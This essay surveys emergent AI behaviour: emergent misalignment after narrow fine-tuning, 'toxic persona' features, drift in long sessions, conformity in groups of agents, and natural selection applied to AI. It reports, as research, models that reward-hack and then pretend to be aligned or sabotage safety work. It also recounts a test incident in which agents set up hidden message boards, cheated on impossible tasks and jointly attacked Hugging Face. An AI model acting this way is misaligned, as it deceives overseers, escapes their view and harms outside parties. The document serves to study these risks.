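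*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a program with a security flaw and no comment. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, and 20 per cent were counted as *misaligned*, meaning roughly that they were harmful or contrary to human values. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the share was about 50 per cent.

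Betley and colleagues trained other models for comparison:

- Models trained on secure answers to similar requests showed almost no misalignment, so practice at coding was not the cause.
- When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model saw the same flawed programs and again showed almost none.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code model still mostly refused such requests.

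The most informative comparison is with insecure code that was requested. The programs were identical and only the reason for writing them differed, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

A model can also become misaligned from training data that contains no code. Researchers asked a model to be "evil and misaligned" while continuing lists of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the lists without showing it that instruction. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the researchers formatted their questions like the training data.

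### Did anyone see it coming?

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item in a long list of experimental results, some real and some invented. Mixing them was a good precaution, because people who know how an experiment came out tend to think they would have guessed the result. Owain Evans, who led the project, wrote in a post quoted by Boing Boing (2025) that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler. The post doesn't give the number of researchers or their ratings. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* adds that, as far as its authors know, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour.

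Whether emergent misalignment was unforeseen even in kind depends on how broadly we describe it. Researchers had known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the new examples are harmless, so a cautious developer could have expected some loss of safety. But that loss usually meant that the model refused fewer harmful requests. The insecure-code model was trained narrowly in one kind of bad behaviour and developed many others, and this more specific effect seems to have been unforeseen in kind in early 2025. It can now be anticipated, and developers who fine-tune a model on flawed answers know to test it on unrelated questions.

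The supplement also defends the word "emergent" on the grounds that the effect is much stronger in larger models and nearly absent in GPT-4o mini. This only loosely matches how Wei and colleagues use the word. Other researchers have since found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, although it generally gets stronger with size. Finding a simple variable inside the network that explains the misaligned answers would justify the word better, and is the sort of evidence Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

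### The villain in the model

Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, suggests how the effect might arise. A well-meaning assistant is unlikely to write insecure code for a trusting user, but a malicious one is more likely to. Each training step makes the insecure answers more probable, and one way to do that is to make the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only when writing code would be enough, but every training example shows bad behaviour, so no example trains the assistant to stay well-meaning elsewhere.

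In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a malicious character inside the network. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* drawn from a large set, here 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after it had trained on bad advice, and picked out 1,000 candidate features whose activity had grown. Then they strengthened or weakened these features to see how the model's answers changed.

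Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most effective represented what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. As with the board positions in Othello-GPT, changing the internal variable changed the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence that the variable affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

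Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for incorrect answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than 6,000 written examples. The model could hardly have learned from rewards what a malicious character is like, which suggests that it already had some representation of one. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona".

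The character probably comes from the text that models learn from before they are trained as assistants. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a public training dataset for text connected with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

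### How solid is the effect?

Many teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, but the reported percentages are less reliable than they look. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) complain that most studies still use a small set of questions and a single score that depends heavily on the grading model and the researchers' choice of threshold. The score can also count incompetent answers as malicious.

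Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each model, they left out questions on the subject it had trained on. Models that had trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, so the effect did not come from the test questions. But two models with the same overall score could misbehave in different ways, one perhaps by deceiving and another by giving dangerous advice. This suggests that one "toxic persona" is not enough to predict how a model will misbehave, though Wang and colleagues did find ten relevant features. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to the seed.

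It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the effect. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o's good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast initial recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back out. They conclude that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implies and may partly reflect superficial properties of the data. This makes the effect harder to predict, and it can still do harm because a developer's own training data will have superficial properties too.

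In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and from it could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Some of what had surprised people was therefore measurable in advance, but predicting it would have required knowing which questions to ask and having results from earlier fine-tuned models to learn from.

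### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment can also occur together. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. As *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the result, models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. The coding tasks did not reward any of these other behaviours.

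The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly did not follow. This works in the same way as the request for insecure code in Betley and colleagues' comparison, because taking a shortcut is not a sign of bad character when the instructions permit it.

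Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. They trained it five times with each version of the instructions. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, for example by fabricating an offence by a colleague. With inoculation prompting, the cheating models were about as well aligned as those that had never cheated. However, another team found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models it tested.

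Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found less spread from cheating to other misbehavior. Their model learned to cheat on real coding tasks and became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Wang and colleagues reserved "misalignment" for malicious intent and for promoting illegal or unethical acts, so a model could deceive its users without counting as broadly misaligned.

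Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a respectable way to help developers find flaws. The model seemed to absorb the lesson, and it spoke well of reward hacking even when challenged. The same idea had worked as an instruction, but after learning to cheat, the protected models were more misaligned than the unprotected ones. On a combined score where higher is worse, the protected runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and the unprotected ones from 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad character that they were supposed to break.

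By the time of the Anthropic study, researchers could have predicted that misconduct would spread, though not easily the particular forms it took. Betley and colleagues had shown that training a model in one sort of bad behaviour could produce others, and many models already cheated on tests. It was more surprising that the documents backfired, because the researchers had reason to expect success and their tests of the model's beliefs had all come out as they hoped. One possible warning sign was that, even before the reinforcement learning, the model trained on the documents behaved worse than the original in one of the misalignment scenarios.

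Internal measurements may give some warning here too. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a proposed precursor of reward hacking inside coding models. This signal began to rise about 40 training steps before the reward hacking, and about 45 steps before the models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Like the previous-token head in Howe's experiment, it is useful only to someone who already knows which behaviour to watch for.

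### Drift during long use

A model's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed. A developer usually begins the context with instructions about how the model should behave, and these make up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. A 200-word instruction is 20 per cent of the first 1,000 words but 0.2 per cent of the first 100,000. Attention isn't proportional to length, so the instruction's influence can't be inferred from its share of the text. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites one study that found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and others in which models followed their instructions less as conversations grew longer.

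The most detailed recent test, *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 57 long sessions in which people had done real programming work with coding agents. The researchers copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect anything later. A model might reply in a new conversation that it has no preferences, but enthusiastically choose Python after hours of debugging.

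For comparison, Ding and colleagues asked the models the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the model's usual assistant manner. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Context length alone therefore does not explain the change.

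The drift often appeared by the earliest point that the researchers measured and did not steadily grow, which suggests that the models were not slowly developing personalities. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in a jumbled order, had a comparable effect. The change apparently came from real programming work in general rather than from the model's particular history with one user. One short exchange that reminded the model how to behave restored its usual manner in nearly all the models the researchers tried it on. Ding and colleagues state that they do not assume a lasting self that could change.

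A chattier manner is mostly harmless, but it can break software that expects an exact format. When the researchers asked some of the drifted models for a single command and nothing else, the models were more likely to add explanations. They were no worse at continuing the original programming task, and they used their tools more accurately than after the filler, presumably because the context contained useful information about the task.

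An agent can also lose track of its purpose. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift*, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that needs information for a report may keep searching after finding it. Each search looks reasonable by itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with simulated stock trading in which several models drifted from their goals. The main cause seemed to be pattern-matching, meaning that the agents tended to continue whatever the context showed them already doing.

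Developers don't want this kind of drift, but they can now expect it. A language model continues its context, so a context full of searches makes another search more likely. Developers cannot yet predict which models will drift or when, because neither model family nor reasoning ability explained the differences that Ding and colleagues found. They studied single sessions, and drift might be worse in a product with a memory. If a drifted agent writes notes that a program later adds to new contexts, starting a new conversation will not fully remove the drift.

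### Is any of this new?

One objection is that in each case the system only returned what people had put into it. The villain came from stories on the web, the cheating from badly written tests, and the repeated searches from the agent's own context. On this view, calling such behaviour emergent makes a fault in the data or the reward sound like a mysterious development inside the machine.

Vetter and colleagues' evidence supports the objection's account of where the misaligned character comes from. Krakauer and colleagues would also agree that behaviour alone cannot show emergence in a system trained on so much human writing. The objection is weaker for hide-and-seek, because nobody gave those agents examples of box surfing or any other strategy. Box surfing did depend on the reward and the simulated physics, but only in the way a glider depends on the rules of the Game of Life.

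A known source also doesn't make a behaviour predictable. The stories about villains had been in the training data for years, and anyone could have read the 6,000 insecure programs, yet the researchers in the survey were surprised. To foresee the result, they would have had to know how the model connected insecure code with malice, and that connection was in the network's parameters, not in either set of texts. Wang and colleagues found a usable description of it only after they had seen the misaligned answers and knew what to look for.

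## What new behaviour appears when many AI agents interact?

The connection between insecure code and malice lay inside one network, so a thorough enough test of that network could have found it. But some behaviour exists only in groups, because each agent's output becomes part of what the other agents respond to. Developers often test one copy of a model and then run thousands, so even an accurate test can give them the wrong idea of what the thousands will do.

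Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents check each document and decide by majority vote, and each agent is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five fail on the same documents, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Testing one agent can't distinguish these cases, because it is right 90 per cent of the time in both.

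Agents may also share a resource, such as a server that can handle 500 requests a second. A test with one agent that sends one request a second will show no problem, but 1,000 such agents will overload the server, even though each behaves exactly as it did in the test.

AI models can copy a group's wrong answers even on questions they answer correctly alone. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint in which researchers asked models easy visual questions, such as which of two lines was as long as a third. Each model answered every question correctly when asked alone. When the prompt said that other participants had picked the wrong line, the models began to pick it too, and they did so more often if those participants were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

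Feedback is the hardest effect to see in a single agent. An agent's actions change its surroundings, and that change then affects it through the other agents.

### The flash crash

Trading programs demonstrated feedback in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. After earlier losses that day, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 600 more points in five minutes, then regained most of those 600 within about twenty minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly reported that September that an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

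Under this rule, the fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency trading programs raised the volume by buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, so keeping the fund's sales to 9 per cent of the market was less cautious than it looked. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices steadied after the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds.

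A rough calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose, ignoring all other trading, that each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times in the next minute. The program will then sell 0.09*n* contracts for each one it sold before. Its sales shrink from minute to minute if *n* is below about 11 and grow if *n* is above it. Nobody could learn *n* by testing the programs separately, because it depends on how they trade with one another. (The fund's program may not have been the only cause. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in the same market.)

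Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, classify the harm that interacting AI systems could do to large parts of society. They worked out two scenarios, a "smart" electricity grid and a welfare system, and found five patterns:

- herding among trading agents, which makes prices swing
- tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without ever agreeing to
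- chaotic markets caused by different kinds of agents interacting
- communication between agents that nobody designed
- implicit social scoring, in which agents come to rate people although no one set up a rating system

These are scenarios rather than measurements, so they show what to look for but not how likely it is. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components". The flash crash fits this definition only if "single" means "studied one at a time", because regulators explained the crash from the programs' behaviour once they had records of how the programs traded with one another.

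### How agents settle on a convention

Researchers can study such effects more easily in a game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses the *naming game*, in which two agents picked at random from a group each choose a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt includes its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a group, so the agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to get the whole group to agree on a letter.

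Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. With all four models, each group settled on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did too, in about the same number of whole-group rounds. People who play the naming game in laboratories also arrive at shared names. The standard theory of the game predicted the course of the experiment with agents fairly well.

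The theory also predicts that each letter will win equally often, but some letters won much more often than others. Sometimes the agents' first choices explain this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all of them picked A in their first game, so the group settled on A. But in the main experiment, which used ten letters that did not include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable preference in their first choices, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

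To find the source of this collective bias, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and looked at how one model, Llama 3.1, chose in its first three games:

| Game | Share of agents choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one game, the agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not, whichever letter it was. They began to favour M after failing twice. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. From then on, agents met M more often, and successful matches reinforced it.

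The model was therefore biased from the start in how it responds to two failures in a row. A test that begins with an empty memory never puts the model in that situation, but interacting with other agents soon will.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always played the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent has been enough. Among the AI agents, the necessary share ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and were in larger groups, so these figures are not an exact comparison of the models. The necessary share also depended on which letter the group was using, so a figure measured for one convention may be far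 too high or too low for another.

### A model of agreement

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used an even simpler game in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Their agents had no memory and received no reward. Half of each group started with the option "k" and half with "z". At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' current choices and replied with the option it would support. The researchers swapped the two labels at random between steps so that any bias a model had towards one letter would cancel out.

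Let *m* be the difference between the numbers of agents holding the two options, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly divided, 1 when everyone holds the first option and −1 when everyone holds the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chooses the first option with a probability of about

P = ½[1 + tanh(*bm*)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and *b*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agents conform. If *b* is 0, the agents ignore one another and choose at random. If *b* is very large, they always join the majority.

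When every agent in a large group has chosen again, the new value of *m* will be close to 2P − 1, which is tanh(*bm*). The group stops changing when the new value equals the old one, that is, when

*m* = tanh(*bm*)

Suppose 55 agents out of every 100 hold the first option, so *m* is 0.1. Applying the formula repeatedly gives very different results for two similar values of *b*:

| Rounds | *m* if *b* = 0.9 | *m* if *b* = 1.2 |
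|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

When *b* is 0.9, the lead disappears. When *b* is 1.2, the lead grows until about 83 agents in 100 hold the first option. The threshold is exactly 1, because tanh(*bm*) is almost equal to *bm* when *m* is small, so each round multiplies a small lead by *b*. In the experiment the agents chose one at a time, which affects how fast the group settles but not where. The same equation appears in a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest once the metal is cool enough.

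If we start at −0.1 instead, the group goes to −0.66, an equally large majority for the second option. If we start at exactly 0, with *b* at 1.2, the first few random choices decide which side the group takes, and each side is equally likely to win. Someone who has measured *b* can therefore predict that the group will take a side and how large the majority will be, but not which side will win. Once one side has a clear lead in a large group, the winner becomes predictable too, because chance is then very unlikely to reverse the lead.

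Complete agreement requires a larger *b*. When everyone holds the same option, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2*b*) of choosing the other one. The expected number of dissenters per round in a group of N agents is therefore below one only if *b* is more than half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same condition through a longer derivation. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, a group can still become unanimous by luck, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the group's size.

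### How well the model fits

The paper's formula fitted nine of the ten models well, which is slightly weaker than De Marzo's claim, quoted in Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model they tested obeys the same mathematical law. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went against the majority to some extent when the group was nearly evenly divided. The fit also depended on the wording of the question. Five prompts asked for more or less the same thing, but two of them produced a very different curve with Llama 3 70B, and one did so to a lesser degree with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not cancel out the preference.

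The model's predictions about groups were fairly accurate. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a much weaker tendency to follow the majority, never did.

For most models, *b* fell as the group grew, so each had a largest group size at which agreement was practical. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *b* was still well above the necessary value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. The evidence at 1,000 agents is limited, because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement comes from a single run. The limit rose steeply with the models' scores on general tests. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the limit may well be higher for current models, which were not tested.

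It is not clear why *b* falls in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) points out that the threshold of 1 does not depend on group size, so the limit must come from the agents' responses. It found that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length, but detect a weak one less easily as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had tested whether the models were simply bad at counting by asking them which of two letters was more common in a list. Most did about as well with 501 letters as with 51, and GPT-3.5 Turbo even did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the longest, most evenly balanced lists. Both results could be right if a model counts carefully when asked to count, but not when asked for its opinion.

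Agents may behave differently when they have something to gain or lose. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that most open-source models reached a consensus less often than people did and followed the majority less consistently. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents played a game in which they described things to one another. Agreement was 8 per cent stronger than in all-human groups when one member in eight was an AI agent, but 23 per cent weaker when one in three was, so a trial with only a few agents would have given a misleading prediction for groups with more.

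### When a group settles on the option its members like less

The simple model assumes that agents have no preference of their own. We can add one by writing *m* = tanh(*bm* + *h*), where *h* measures how much the agents prefer the first option. With *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group picks the first option 60 per cent of the time. The group can settle with 99 per cent of agents holding that option, but it can also settle with about 97 per cent holding the second, because the influence of the majority outweighs each agent's own preference.

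Dolan describes a second preprint by De Marzo and others in which this seems to have happened. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about topics such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents often settled for a long time on a position that went against their safety training or their own preferences, because it had gained an early majority by chance. A few agents programmed always to support the unwanted opinion could also convert the rest, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed those agents. This fits the model, in which the stubborn agents only have to push the group past the point between the two stable states, and the ordinary agents then keep one another in the new state.

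Neither preprint has been peer reviewed, and the models chose between short statements in a setting where their choices had no consequences. Still, the result matters for safety testing because a developer who questioned each agent alone would have recorded mostly acceptable answers.

### Shared training or interaction?

A sceptic can object that copies of one model with one prompt will naturally behave alike, because they have the same parameters and instructions. On this view, their agreement needs no more explanation than a thousand calculators giving the same sum.

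For the groups that settled on the letter A, the objection is correct, because the agents preferred A before they had met anyone. To test it in other groups, researchers can run the same number of copies with the same prompt but no contact. If the isolated copies agree as often as the connected ones, interaction has not increased agreement. If 24 isolated agents choose between two words and have no preference, the chance that they all choose the same word is about one in eight million. Even if each agent picks a certain word 90 per cent of the time, all 24 will pick it in only 8 per cent of trials. So if a group always becomes unanimous, its agents must either share an almost total preference or influence one another.

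De Marzo and colleagues built part of this control into their experiment. They started with evenly divided groups and swapped the labels so that a shared liking for a letter could not favour either side for long. An ordinary shared preference therefore could not have made the groups unanimous.

The best evidence comes from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which varied only the size of the group. The agents played the naming game with two words and remembered their last five games, so there were only 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones at the start. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every history. They used this table of probabilities to simulate groups of thousands, and checked that smaller groups of real model copies behaved the same way.

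The model, prompt and words stayed the same, so any difference between small and large groups had to come from interaction. In one test, a single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With other pairs of words, interaction strengthened a preference the agents already had, or produced one where they had none.

Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White"). In the simple model, the side a group picks is a matter of chance at any size, because the two options are perfectly symmetrical. But if the agents treat the options even slightly differently, a large enough group will choose the same side every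 time, so someone who has seen one large group can predict the next.

The objection is still partly right, because training determines how an agent responds to its history. When choosing between "her" and "his", agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". The collective result depended on both the model's training and the interaction. Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of a single model, so we do not know whether mixed groups would be less uniform.

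Flint and colleagues also show that studying one agent can, in principle, be enough to predict how a group behaves. They made their predictions from a complete table of one agent's responses, but they had to simulate the groups or do new mathematics. An agent that reads free text has far too many possible histories for such a table. Strange behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or in the Emergence World simulations is therefore worth comparing with what isolated copies of the same agents would have done.

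### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between AI agents occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

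About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to its systems and obtained some private data, and nobody had instructed them to do any of this.

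Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score without solving the task. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

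All the causes of group behaviour in simpler systems seem to have been present here. In early July, before the attack, heavy use by the agents had brought down the service they shared. The agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Through their messages, agents spread this error to others that might not have made it alone.

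Agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. However, the LessWrong edition of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, includes the reasoning of an agent that judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

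The agents divided up the work and developed conventions, such as the words HOLD and VETO, to avoid interfering with one another. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. METR found that the group achieved some results no agent could have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. But the agents also had trouble cooperating, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

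These agents also had similar training. OpenAI believes that the habit of communicating spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to work together, and it found that unauthorised communication increased during one training run that contributed to the main model involved. Even so, most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board. This suggests that training alone was not enough to produce the behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat. A better experiment would give the same model the same impossible tasks, with and without a service that lets the agents communicate.

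METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to METR's conclusions were disclosed.

### What people had anticipated

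Cheating on the test was a predictable kind of behaviour. OpenAI points to examples of reward hacking from a decade earlier. Seven months before the incident, Darius and colleagues had listed the risk that agents might communicate in ways nobody designed, though they were writing about agents in an electricity grid.

OpenAI also had more specific warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May, a team at the company noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. But the people who repaired the shared service after it broke down in July did not know what the messages meant. Their repair happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

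The scale of the cooperation, the sacrifice of individual scores and the attack on an outside company appear to have surprised even specialists. One investigator titled a post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A test of one agent in a sealed environment could have shown that it was willing to cheat, but not what it would do after finding hundreds of others with the same problem.

Within hours of starting work after the July repair, different agents had set up two new message boards, about five hours apart. Anyone who understood what had happened in May could have predicted that a board would appear, but it would have been much harder to predict that most of the agents would gather on the later one.

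## Is the development of AI a form of evolution?

The agents that met on OpenAI's message boards picked up habits from one another, but no one has reported that any of them produced a modified copy of itself. People who say that AI is evolving often mean only that it changes in this way or keeps getting better, but biologists use the word more narrowly. Biologists also know a lot about what natural selection tends to produce, including parasites and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, so it is useful to know whether any part of AI development works by natural selection.

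### Three conditions and an equation

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection by three conditions, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote in full. In simpler words, they are:

- *Variation.* The members of a population differ.
- *Differences in reproduction.* Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
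- *Heredity.* Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic show why natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. If all the bacteria are equally vulnerable, any that survive are lucky, and their descendants will be no harder to kill. If a few are resistant but cannot pass their resistance on, the next generation will be no more resistant than the last. If nobody uses the antibiotic, resistant bacteria have no advantage and need not become more common.

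None of the conditions requires DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI and loosens the third to require only that each version resemble the one before it. He calls this condition *retention*, and it does not require parents and offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue similarly that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce.

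The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, puts the conditions into numbers. Suppose each member of a population has an amount *z* of some trait and leaves *w* copies in the next generation. If the copies are exact, the average of *z* changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average of *w*, and Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which measures how much *w* and *z* rise and fall together. It equals the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages.

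Suppose three AI assistants start with the same number of users, and they differ in how often they flatter them. The numbers are invented:

| Assistant | Share of replies that flatter (*z*) | Users next year for each user now (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 |
| B | 20% | 1 |
| C | 30% | 4 |

The average of *z* is 20 and the average of *w* is 2. The average of *w* × *z* is (10 + 20 + 120)/3 = 50, so the covariance is 50 − 40 = 10. Dividing by the average of *w* gives a rise of 5 percentage points. We can check this by counting. For every three users now there will be six next year, four of them with assistant C, so the average user will get flattery in (10 + 20 + 4 × 30)/6 = 25 per cent of replies, up from 20, even though none of the assistants has changed.

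The covariance would be zero if the assistants all flattered equally often, or if flattery did not affect their popularity. The equation's second term accounts for heredity. It is the average of *w* × Δ*z* divided by w̄, where Δ*z* is the change from a parent to its copy. Suppose C's developer notices the flattery and retrains the next version to flatter in 15 per cent of replies instead of 30. The second term is then 4 × (−15)/3 divided by 2, or −10 points. The average falls from 20 to 15 per cent, although users still favour the assistant that flatters them most. Much of the dispute over whether AI will evolve in a dangerous direction is about which of these two terms will be larger.

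### Gradient descent

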